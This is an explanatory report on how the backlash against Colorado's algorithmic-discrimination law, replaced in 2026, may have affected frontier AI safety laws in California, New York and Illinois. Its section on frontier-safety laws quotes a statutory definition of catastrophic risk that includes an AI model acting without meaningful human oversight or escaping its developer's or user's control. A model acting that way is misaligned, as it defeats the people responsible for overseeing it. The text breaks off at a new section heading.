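# The backlash against algorithmic-discrimination laws and its effect on other AI regulation

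## Two kinds of AI law and how a fight over one could affect the other

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2024 state legislatures have been writing their own rules. Much of the controversy has been over two kinds of bill. An algorithmic-discrimination law requires companies to take steps to prevent discrimination when they build or use AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. A frontier-safety law requires developers of the most capable AI models to disclose or manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

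Colorado passed the best-known algorithmic-discrimination law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before it ever applied. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Connecticut's legislature failed twice to pass one before it settled on a narrower version. Critics relied heavily on the argument that AI regulation drives away investment, jobs and new products. Yet California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier-safety laws during the same backlash, so it is not obvious whether the fight over discrimination laws hurt frontier-safety legislation, helped it or had no effect. The two kinds of law share some critics and supporters, but their provisions overlap very little.

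### Algorithmic-discrimination laws

A company of 200 people might buy software to score résumés and interview only the applicants who score well. Colorado's original statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), called the software's maker a developer and the hiring company a deployer, and would have required both to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination means unlawful different treatment of people in a protected group, or unlawfully different effects on them, that results from using an AI system. Protected characteristics include race, sex, age and disability.

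Hiring software that learns from a firm's past hires may score women lower even if nobody intended it to. Lawyers use the term disparate impact for harm that falls more heavily on a protected group without any intent to discriminate. American employment law already covers some of these cases. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that workers can challenge a practice that falls more heavily on one group, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. Even an employer who shows this can lose by refusing a less discriminatory alternative. These lawsuits come after the harm, whereas Colorado's statute would have required the hiring company to act beforehand by writing an impact assessment, a review of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards, and by telling applicants that it was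 using AI.

These duties covered "consequential decisions", meaning those with a large effect on someone's access to schooling, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or essential government services. An AI system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in one, meaning its output assisted the decision and could change the result. The résumé scorer counts as high-risk, even though a manager makes the final choice. The duties applied when a company offered such a system or used it on people, and the statute exempted most research and testing before a product reached the market. Only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the statute, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it but could still bring claims under older civil-rights laws.

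Colorado's replacement law provides for notices to consumers, correction of wrong data and human review of adverse decisions, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so strictly speaking, Colorado no longer has an algorithmic-discrimination law.

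### Frontier-safety laws

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. A company with $2 billion in yearly revenue would become a frontier developer as soon as it began training a general-purpose model with the intent to use that much computing power, even if it had no customers for the model yet. It would have to publish its plan for handling catastrophic risk, including risk from models that it uses only in-house.

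Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. This narrow definition excludes discrimination in hiring, whatever its scale.

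Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and its start date was January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Only the attorney general can seek its penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois followed with laws that use a virtually identical definition of catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's amended law and Illinois's law both start on January 1, 2027. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to the law firm Clark Hill.

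Both kinds of law can apply to the same use of AI. Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the example of a business owner who filters résumés with ChatGPT. The company behind the chatbot might have to comply with both kinds of law, but the business owner has to comply only with the discrimination law. *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) cites a federal estimate that up to 83% of employers use algorithms to help in hiring. Frontier-safety laws, by contrast, cover a small number of very large AI developers, which is probably the biggest political difference between the two kinds of law.

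### Where the discrimination bills came from

Concern about biased algorithms predates chatbots. In 2015, Amazon discovered that a résumé-screening algorithm it had built but never used penalized women. In June 2022, the US attorney in Manhattan sued Meta over an advertising system that disproportionately showed Black users housing ads for majority-Black zip codes and white users ads for majority-white ones. Meta agreed to add a second algorithm to rebalance the results. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* recounts both cases and surveys 75 state and federal bills from January 2022 to September 2024, 44 of which expressly targeted AI bias.

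The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has special rules for automated decisions with "legal or similarly significant" effects on a person. Almost all the state proposals borrowed that idea to define which decisions they cover, according to *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that gets most of its money from the private sector.

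New York City's 2021 law on hiring algorithms covered only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgment. Rice and colleagues cite an investigation of 391 employers that found only 18 posted audits and 13 notices. Civil-rights groups argued that employers could escape a narrow law by having someone rubber-stamp the software's choice, while industry groups feared that broad wording would cover calculators and spreadsheets. Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 of 2024 introduced "substantial factor" as a compromise, and Colorado adopted it, though neither side liked it.

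State legislators openly shared the template with one another. In *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, dozens of them wrote that they had been working together since 2022 and would release draft model bills by the beginning of January. James Maroney, the Democratic state senator behind Connecticut's bill, chaired the group's steering committee, which also included Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and the Texas Republican Giovanni Capriglione. By October 2024 this Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had more than 200 members from over 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), which convened it. According to MultiState's *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), the bills of 2025 built on the Colorado and Connecticut texts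 and shared three main features: the reasonable-care duty, impact assessments and notice to consumers. In February 2025 Ball listed ten more states where similar laws were under consideration or on the way.

Some of the wording came from the EU's AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk. Ball compared the Act's exemptions with those in Virginia's bill. The Act exempts a system intended to "perform a narrow procedural task", to improve the result of finished human work, to detect patterns in past decisions, or to do preparatory work for an assessment. Virginia's bill had the same four exemptions in nearly the same words, and Colorado's statute had two of them. But Rice and colleagues trace the usual definition of AI to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and the exemptions for self-testing and for recruiting a more diverse pool of applicants to a model bill from the Lawyers'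 Committee, an American civil-rights group. Disparate impact is also a doctrine of American law. Ball said the bills imported major parts of the AI Act, which is fair for the matching passages but too strong for the bills as a whole.

Ball named the Future of Privacy Forum as the proximate cause of the bills' rapid spread. Nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced such a bill, the bills often used identical language, and the Forum's staff had written broadly supportive op-eds. Ball conceded that nobody could say who "led" the drafting, but he found it hard to believe that the Forum had been entirely neutral. He said it had helped export European technology regulation to American statehouses.

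Jules Polonetsky, chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum, answered its critics in a statement the Forum published on February 25, 2025. He wrote that the Forum "does not work to import European-style regulation" and that lawmakers drove the agenda while the Forum "served as a neutral facilitator". He said it had played no part in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with a conservative think tank. He also announced that the Forum would withdraw from the working group.

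Neither account settles who wrote what. Polonetsky's specific denial covered only Texas, and five months earlier Rice and colleagues had written that the Forum "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals", which seems to describe more than hosting meetings. But the legislators had met for two years and announced that they would circulate model bills, and that would be enough to explain why their bills look alike. Bedayn and colleagues reported that Maroney had already faced the opposite accusation in 2024, that these were "industry-written bills", and had replied by pointing to the money industry was spending to defeat them.

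Because the bills shared a template, an objection to Colorado's wording usually applied to Virginia's and Connecticut's too, so trouble in one state easily spread to the next. It would not necessarily spread to a different kind of AI law, but there was overlap among the legislators involved. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, a frontier-safety bill that MultiState (2025) describes as similar to California's, had signed the legislators' open letter alongside Maroney and Rodriguez.

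### Five routes for spillover

Spillover means that the fight over one kind of AI law affects the fate or content of another kind. It could happen in at least five ways, some of which would have opposite effects.

Opponents of algorithmic-discrimination laws can reuse the innovation argument against frontier-safety laws, because nothing in it is specific to hiring software. In *Striking the Balance*, its testimony to the working group, the Software & Information Industry Association said that overly prescriptive rules may hinder growth and that states should avoid a patchwork of laws. The testimony would still work if "frontier models" replaced "high-risk uses". TechNet, a lobby for technology executives, wanted the discrimination bills of 2024 to allow "innovation to flourish", and an analysis from the California Assembly lists it among the groups that opposed California's frontier-safety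 bill unless its sponsors amended it. That alone is weak evidence of spillover, since TechNet would presumably resist costly rules for its members whatever had happened in Colorado. Spillover would mean that the earlier fight made the argument more persuasive the second time, for example by letting lobbyists point to a state that had come to regret its law.

Politicians can also grow wary of AI bills without any lobbying. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the 2024 law while "concerned about the impact this law may have on an industry", as quoted by MultiState. A governor in that position, or a legislator who has watched a colleague spend two sessions on an AI bill that failed, may decide to avoid AI legislation altogether. This caution can keep legislators from drafting bills at all, which leaves researchers no votes to study.

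Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is blunter. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so a state law loses its force to the extent that it conflicts with an act of Congress or Congress has expressly displaced it. Under one clause, California's Senate Bill 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Another clause displaces city and county rules, adopted since the start of 2025, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. How much state law a federal act displaces depends on its wording. An act against state laws "regulating AI" would displace both discrimination and frontier-safety laws, even if every complaint in Congress had concerned hiring software, while an act confined to discrimination rules would leave frontier-safety laws standing. Ball, however, expected preemption to become harder as more states passed discrimination laws, because members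 of Congress would hesitate to take power from the states they represent.

A fight over discrimination law could also affect other AI laws through the courts, though more slowly. The AI company xAI has sued over Colorado's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the case might delay the replacement as well. How far any ruling reaches depends on its grounds. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* describes growing doubt about whether disparate-impact rules can survive recent Supreme Court decisions, since a company that adjusts its results to even them out between groups may itself be discriminating on purpose. A ruling on that ground would not affect a law about bioweapons. A ruling that a state may not force an AI company to publish statements about its own risks would be far more dangerous to other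 AI laws, because Colorado's 2024 statute and California's frontier-safety law both require such statements. A federal trial court's decision binds no other court, and an appeals court's binds only the federal courts in its own circuit. Colorado, California, New York and Illinois are in four different circuits, so only a Supreme Court decision would bind the courts in all of them.

The backlash may instead help frontier-safety bills, because a law that covers a few giant developers looks modest next to one that covers any employer with résumé software. The findings in Senate Bill 53 include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which addresses a standard complaint about the discrimination bills. Its drafters may not have been thinking of Colorado, however. Newsom had vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which Goodwin describes as a stricter version of the same law, in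 2024, and that veto was reason enough to write a narrower bill.

### What would count as evidence

The easiest way to test whether one event influenced another is to check which came first. Virginia's veto in 2025 could not have influenced Newsom's veto of Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. Polis had already signed Colorado's law by then, so it could have influenced Newsom, but the order of events alone cannot show that it did.

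Explicit references to Colorado's law are stronger evidence of influence, such as when a veto message, floor speech or federal order cites it as a reason to reject or override another measure. But even these can overstate the law's influence. Someone who already wanted to block every state AI law will pick the least popular one as an example, so the reference shows how that person argued the case, which may have little to do with their motives.

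Changes in votes or bill text are better evidence of an effect. A legislator might support a frontier-safety bill before a fight over algorithmic discrimination and oppose it afterwards, or sponsors might cut duties from a bill and cite the earlier fight as their reason. The text matters as much as the vote because the backlash can weaken a frontier-safety law's duties even if the law passes.

It is hard to show that the backlash against Colorado's law affected frontier-safety bills, because there are several other explanations for what happened to them. Some of the same trade associations lobbied on both kinds of bill. General hostility to regulation could also sink both kinds without the fight over one affecting the other. In February 2025, for example, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the EU had regulated AI too quickly and that the Trump administration would not follow.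 And some opponents of frontier-safety bills objected to the bills themselves. A convincing case therefore needs evidence that general hostility would not produce, such as opponents criticizing a frontier-safety bill for the vagueness of "substantial factor" or the burden on small deployers, when those problems are peculiar to Colorado's statute and the bill contains neither. If a frontier-safety bill instead benefited from the contrast with Colorado's law, good evidence would be a sponsor promoting it as narrower than that law. A comparison with Senate Bill 1047 would not show this, since that was itself a frontier-safety bill.

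## Colorado: a law passed, delayed and replaced

Senate Bill 24-205 went through Colorado's legislature in four weeks. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, introduced it on April 10, 2024, and the House passed it 41–22 on May 8, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its duties were due to start on February 1, 2026, which gave lawmakers almost two years to make changes, and they later postponed the start date to allow more time.

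### What the 2024 law would have required

The duty of reasonable care applied to risks of algorithmic discrimination that a company knew of or could reasonably foresee. Reasonable care is a flexible standard, familiar from accident cases, and a company often learns whether it has met it only after something goes wrong. Under the statute, a court would therefore presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had completed a list of tasks and followed any rules from the attorney general. The attorney general could still rebut this presumption with evidence that the company had been careless. The presumption applied only in cases brought by the attorney general, so a rejected applicant suing under civil-rights law would not have had to overcome it.

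A developer mainly had to disclose information. It had to give each deployer a description of the system's training data and limitations, how it had tested the system for discrimination, and how people should monitor it. It also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned that a system had probably caused algorithmic discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

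Deployers had a longer list of duties. Each needed a risk program, a written policy setting out the people and procedures it would use to find and reduce discrimination. The program had to be reasonable given the company's size and a recognized standard, such as the AI risk framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each deployer also had to write an impact assessment for every high-risk system at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data, risks and performance. In a separate yearly review, the deployer had to check that the system was not discriminating.

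The law also gave rights to the people affected by these decisions. The deployer had to tell them about the system before the decision. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, explain how the system had contributed, name the type and source of the data, and let them correct mistakes. They could also appeal, with human review "if technically feasible".

Companies with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the public summary, provided they did not train the system on their own data and met a few other conditions. They still had to give people notices and a chance to appeal. The statute as written did not require the attorney general to warn a company before suing. A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the problem through its own testing, internal review or user feedback,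 and that it followed a recognized risk framework.

### Opposition before and after the signing

Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed the bill on May 17, 2024, after speculation at the Capitol that he would veto it. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024), he warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. Earlier that month, he had told reporters he was comfortable with the bill because there was ample time to improve it. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he signed "with reservations" and asked industry leaders and others to help "fine tune the provisions" before the start date.

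The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) made the innovation argument to Polis before the bill reached him. On May 7, the day before the House vote, it asked him for a veto on the grounds that the bill could "stifle positive future innovation" and that nobody had first worked out which harms existing law failed to cover. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, objected more specifically that rejected applicants cannot tell whether discrimination was the cause, so people could appeal any decision they disliked. That reading of the statute is correct, but a narrower right to appeal would hardly have worked, since applicants would have needed proof of discrimination to get the review that might reveal it.

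Workday, which sells human-resources software, congratulated Polis and hoped other states would follow. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that the bill was as good as he could have expected, given that its text derived from a model drafted by a human-resources software company. Workday said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and elsewhere but not in Colorado. Scherer still disliked the law's weak enforcement, its small-business exemption and the leeway it gave for trade secrets.

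Opposition grew after the signing. On May 24 trade groups "representing thousands of companies in Colorado" complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that the bill failed to address most of their concerns, and predicted harm to businesses large and small. About 200 technology leaders also wrote to Polis. One of them, the investor Dan Caruso, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that he learned of the bill only after it became law, when confused investors and companies contacted him. He feared that the state would lose investment. He said, for example, that a grocery store with AI in its cash registers might face new reporting requirements even though the store had nothing to do with that AI.

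The example overstates what the statute required. Adding up groceries is not a consequential decision, so the store would have needed no risk program or impact assessment for its registers. A separate clause required any business to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. That clause could conceivably have applied to a self-checkout machine, but a sign would have satisfied it. Still, investors who mistook this disclosure requirement for a compliance program were a problem for Colorado.

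In June 2024 Polis, Rodriguez and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, pledged in an open letter to revise the law and "minimize unintended consequences", according to *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025). They proposed to focus the law on developers of the riskiest systems and to replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. Less than a month after the signing, Rodriguez had thus agreed to reconsider advance disclosure, the feature that set his law apart from older civil-rights law.

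### The task force and the failed bill of May 2025

The 26-member Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. Rodriguez chaired it, and the members included Scherer, a union representative and people from TechNet and the Colorado Technology Association. The task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorts the proposed changes by how much agreement each had.

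Members agreed on only a few "relatively minor" changes. They thought that with more time they could agree on a clearer definition of consequential decisions, on exemptions, on what developers must tell deployers, and on when impact assessments were due. Other changes would have to be part of a larger bargain. For example, industry wanted a different definition of algorithmic discrimination, but public-interest groups would decide whether to accept one based on what companies would still have to do to prevent discrimination.

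On seven matters the task force reported firm disagreement and made no recommendation:

- the definition of "substantial factor"
- whether to keep a duty of care at all
- whether to shrink, keep or expand the small-business exemption
- whether companies should get a chance to fix violations before the attorney general acts
- trade secrets
- the right to appeal
- the attorney general's rulemaking powers, and possibly the start date

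The disputed provisions set out who the law covers, what they must do and what happens if they don't. The disagreement was therefore about the substance of the law, and better drafting would not have resolved it.

Rodriguez tried anyway with Senate Bill 25-318. At its committee hearing on May 5, 2025, two days before the legislature had to adjourn, he offered an amendment to replace the bill's whole text. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025), the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce testified against the bill. TechNet, the Colorado Bankers Association and the Information Technology Industry Council wanted amendments, and the state AFL-CIO, the union federation, was neutral. No witness spoke in favor. Rodriguez then moved to kill his bill, and the committee voted 5–2 to do so.

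Weiser had written to the committee that the bill was inadequate and that he wanted a one-year delay. His objections matter more than most because only he could enforce the law. He argued that AI is hard to separate from ordinary software, so the duties on deployers would apply to many unprepared organizations and create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. He suggested that deployers should perhaps only have to disclose that they used AI in consequential decisions, while developers took over the impact assessments. Startups would be exempt if they had raised at most $10 million, earned at most $5 million and existed for at most five years.

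Hours after the bill died, Polis and Weiser joined four other prominent Democrats, including US Senator Michael Bennet and Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, in a letter asking lawmakers to delay the 2024 law until January 2027. They wrote that a pause would allow a framework that protected fairness "without stifling innovation or driving business away from our state", according to The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025). Polis, who also came to support a federal moratorium on state AI laws, did not get a delay before the session ended. The Gazette reported that Rodriguez had an amendment ready to move the start to April 2026 and that Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, had one to move it to January 2027, but that the committee considered neither. According to the official record, however, the committee voted down an amendment from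 Baisley, 4–3.

### The special session of August 2025

Polis called lawmakers back on August 21, mainly to close a budget gap of roughly $800 million, and put the AI law on the agenda. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora, who had different political affiliations, wrote in a joint letter that Colorado must not let the law take effect in its current form (Colorado Politics, 2025).

Four bills competed. Baisley's would have repealed the 2024 law and affirmed that existing consumer protections applied regardless of the technology a company used. A Senate committee killed it 3–2 on the first day, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025). A House bill would have kept the law only for employment and public safety, exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in revenue, and moved the start to August 2027. A House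 committee killed it 8–4 the same day, according to the Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025).

The two remaining bills had more support. Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, sponsored one for a bipartisan group of moderates. Rodriguez and his allies backed the other, Senate Bill 25B-4, which became the vehicle for a compromise. By Sunday night, August 24, Rodriguez believed he had a deal. It would have simplified the disclosures, let people correct information about themselves, and changed how developers and deployers shared liability, according to Wilson in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*.

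The compromise had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez told the Senate that consumer groups, educators, labor and business had accepted it, but that the technology industry had decided overnight that it preferred to keep the 2024 law. Representative Brianna Titone, a Democratic sponsor, said that the big technology companies "did not want any liability". The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for large technology companies, said only that the proposed deal "fell short".

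Rodriguez and Titone were angry and give only one side of the story, but the split they describe makes sense. Suppose a hospital buys scheduling software and a court finds that the software discriminated against disabled job applicants when assigning interviews. Any share of the damages that the hospital avoids falls on the software company. Employers and banks could therefore accept a deal that the companies selling to them could not. The two groups had united behind the innovation argument when the question was whether the law was too burdensome, but that argument could not settle which of them should bear the burden.

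Rodriguez cut his bill down so that it only delayed the law until June 30, 2026. It passed the Senate 29–3 and the House 48–14, with some Democrats voting against it, and Titone took her name off the bill. Polis signed it on August 28, according to Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025). In StateScoop's *Colorado legislature approves delaying state AI act by five months* (2025), Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that Coloradans should not have to wait to understand how opaque algorithms were making decisions about their lives.

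The state was itself a potential deployer, and its budget was in trouble. The 2024 cost estimate had assumed that agencies would request money only if they chose to use AI systems that the law covered. Software makers had since added generative AI to many products that agencies already used, according to the Colorado General Assembly's (2025) cost estimate for Baisley's repeal bill. The General Assembly also noted that most state systems for deciding who gets benefits follow rules that people programmed, without generative AI or similar methods. JBC Staff (2025), the legislature's budget analysts, reviewed a committee-amended version of Rodriguez's bill before it became a simple delay. They expected that version to require a "significant appropriation increase" in its second year. The final version had no such cost because it only changed a date. Agencies that needed money to comply with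 the 2024 law would have to request it through the annual budget process, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025).

### The replacement of 2026

In the fall of 2025 a new working group brought together lawmakers, the governor's office, the attorney general's office and other interested parties. It published a proposal on March 17, 2026, but its members thought it needed more work, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1. The Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. After months of negotiation, the replacement took nine days to pass, compared with the four weeks that opponents had called too fast in 2024. Baisley, Lindstedt and Titone, who had wanted very different things in August 2025, cosponsored the bill.

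The new act drops the term "high-risk AI system" and covers "automated decision-making technology" instead. This is any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about a person, for use in a decision. The new term is broader than the old one in one respect, because it can cover software too simple to count as AI. But the act excludes a long list of tools, including spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. It also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and the usage policy forbids such use.

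Under the replacement law, the technology must also "materially influence" the decision, which means that its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The 2024 law required only that the output assist the decision and be capable of changing it. Legal services are no longer on the list of covered decisions.

The two laws compare as follows for the company from the first section, which has 200 employees and interviews only applicants whose résumés score well.

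| Stage | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the software | Adopt a risk program, write an impact assessment and publish a summary | No equivalent duty; the vendor must supply documentation |
| When someone applies | Tell the applicant directly, if possible | Post a prominent notice or link where people apply |
| After a rejection | Give the principal reasons, the software's contribution, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, describe the decision and the software's role, and explain how to get details |
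| If the applicant finds an error | Correct wrong personal data | Correct wrong facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| If the applicant objects | Allow an appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Offer human review and reconsideration, if commercially reasonable |
| Every year | Check the system for discrimination and redo the assessment | No equivalent duty |
| On discovering discrimination | Tell the attorney general within 90 days | No equivalent duty |
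| If the company breaks the rules | The attorney general can sue without warning | The attorney general must usually allow 60 days for a fix, until 2030 |

If an applicant scores 62 when the cutoff is 70, and the software misread the dates of her last job, both laws let her learn that software was involved, correct the dates and ask a person to look again. The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is stricter about who that person is. It requires a trained reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision, who considers the relevant primary evidence and does not simply default to the software's output. The 2024 law had no such definition. However, the phrase "commercially reasonable" lets a company that receives thousands of applications argue that review would cost too much.

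Now suppose that everything in the applicant's file is correct, including the dates, but the software marks down everyone who took a long break from work. More women than men take such breaks to care for children, so the software rejects more women. The applicant sees only her own result, and the person reviewing it sees one résumé with a gap. The pattern appears only when somebody compares all the women's scores with all the men's. The 2024 law required the company to look for such patterns every year, but the 2026 act does not require anyone to do so.

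Vendors also have less reason to test for bias. The old law required them to explain how they had tested for discrimination and to disclose risks that were "known or reasonably foreseeable". The new law requires them to disclose only known limitations and risks, so a vendor that has never tested for bias may have nothing to disclose.

Lawsuits are the main remaining incentive. Older discrimination law still applies to companies, and compliance with the new act is no defense. The act confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable for discrimination when a covered system influenced the decision, and it requires courts to divide fault according to how much each was to blame. A developer is responsible only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for. The act also voids contract clauses that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other, so a large vendor can no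 longer make its customers pay for bias the vendor caused (Holland & Knight, 2026). The August deal broke down over this issue, and the outcome did not especially favor the technology companies. But an applicant has to suspect discrimination before she can sue, and the notice she gets will probably not give her a reason to suspect it.

Law firms and other commentators disagree about the new law's exemptions, and each side is partly right. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the legislature had eliminated the old law's exemptions for federally regulated companies, while Holland & Knight sees new protections for several industries. Banks lost a clause that would have excused them if their regulators had equivalent rules for AI, but lenders can meet the new notice duties with notices they already send under federal credit law, as long as these contain the required information. Insurers that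 follow Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms automatically comply with the new law in their insurance business. Most health-care companies are exempt except as employers. The new law drops the exemption for companies with fewer than 50 employees, along with the three duties it exempted them from.

### The attorney general's draft rules

The 2026 act requires the attorney general to write rules by January 1, 2027, the day the act takes effect, whereas the 2024 law only allowed him to write them. His department published an interim draft on October 6, 2026, and held a public hearing on October 26. The rules were still in draft at the end of that month.

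Crenshaw (2026), commenting for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected first to the timetable. The department had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies were adapting, but that promise does not bind it. The Chamber asked for the duties in the rules to start at least a year after the final text, or else for a grace period or staged start dates. It also asked for an estimate of compliance costs. The statute sets the start date, so the department may be unable to move it, and the Chamber asked the department to acknowledge this if so.

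The dispute over the phrase "materially influence" matters more, because the phrase determines which decisions the law covers. The draft rules presume that the software's output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the applicant, the manager saw it, and the decision was consistent with it. The company can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the manager independently reviewed substantial information. The Chamber replied that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful manager who reads the résumé and rejects the applicant for her own reasons still falls under the presumption, merely because her decision matched the software's output.

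The Chamber is right that the statute requires an actual effect on the outcome, but only the company can know how the manager decided. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what a manager was thinking when she looked at a score of 62, and companies could avoid the law by having someone glance at each file, the kind of rubber-stamping that civil-rights groups had warned about. Putting the burden of proof on the company seems reasonable, provided ordinary records are enough to meet it.

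Several other objections concern data. The draft requires a company to name the particular brokers, databases, schools and employers that supplied information about an applicant, and presumes that the company knows where its vendors got their information. The Chamber wanted companies to name categories instead. The act lists "sources" separately from types and categories of data, which supports the department's position. But it requires these details only to the extent that the company receives them from the developer, which makes the presumption harder to defend. The draft would also let our applicant see her score of 62, but not demand a correction. The Chamber feared that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a proprietary model operates.

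Crenshaw wrote that human review under the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the power to override the decision. That description omits much of the statute's definition, including the duty to consider primary evidence and the ban on defaulting to the software's output.

In the same week, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, filed joint comments. They called the draft rules a positive step but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's Kara Williams told the hearing that many of the rules would let deployers continue to do so. Even well-drafted rules could not restore the yearly search for discrimination, because the act contains no such duty for the attorney general to enforce.

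The attorney general will have little new money to enforce the act. The legislature first estimated that the bill would require $120,596 in state spending in the 2026–27 budget year (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The signed act appropriates $46,190, enough for two-fifths of a full-time position. The attorney general has other consumer-protection staff, but with so little new funding he will probably depend on complaints to find violations.

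### Retreat or repair

There is a reasonable case that the new act repairs the old law. The attorney general had said he could not sensibly enforce the old duties on deployers. The sponsor of the 2024 law wrote the replacement, and Titone, who had accused technology companies of refusing any liability, backed it. People keep the right to know about the software, correct their data and reach a human, and they gain a deadline for explanations and a better definition of human review. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the change as a shift from regulating high-risk systems toward transparency and consumer rights.

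But the state retreated from the 2024 law's purpose of preventing discrimination. Weiser had suggested moving impact assessments from deployers to developers, who are fewer and know more about how their products work. That would have solved the enforcement problem and still made somebody responsible for finding bias before it harmed people. The legislature dropped the deployers' assessments and did not require any from developers. A company that screens applicants now has to be open about its software and treat anyone who complains fairly, but discrimination that nobody notices is covered only by older laws that already applied to it.

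Federal pressure was probably not the original cause of the law's replacement. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and xAI's lawsuit led a federal court to pause enforcement of the 2024 law on April 27, 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Both may have led the legislature to act faster. But in June 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had already proposed moving from advance disclosure to investigations after the fact, and the working group published its proposal six weeks before the court acted.

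The argument that the law would hurt innovation helped to bring it down, though little evidence supported the argument. The law never took effect, so nobody could count the companies that left because of it or the products that it stopped. Investors and trade groups predicted losses, and Colorado's leading Democrats found the predictions credible enough to repeat. Some of the Democrats' objections were specific to this kind of law. Weiser worried about enforcing complicated duties against every sort of organization that uses software, a concern that would make little sense for a law covering a few frontier developers. But Polis's warning about a patchwork of state rules could be made against any state AI law.

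## Colorado's failed bill to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI companies

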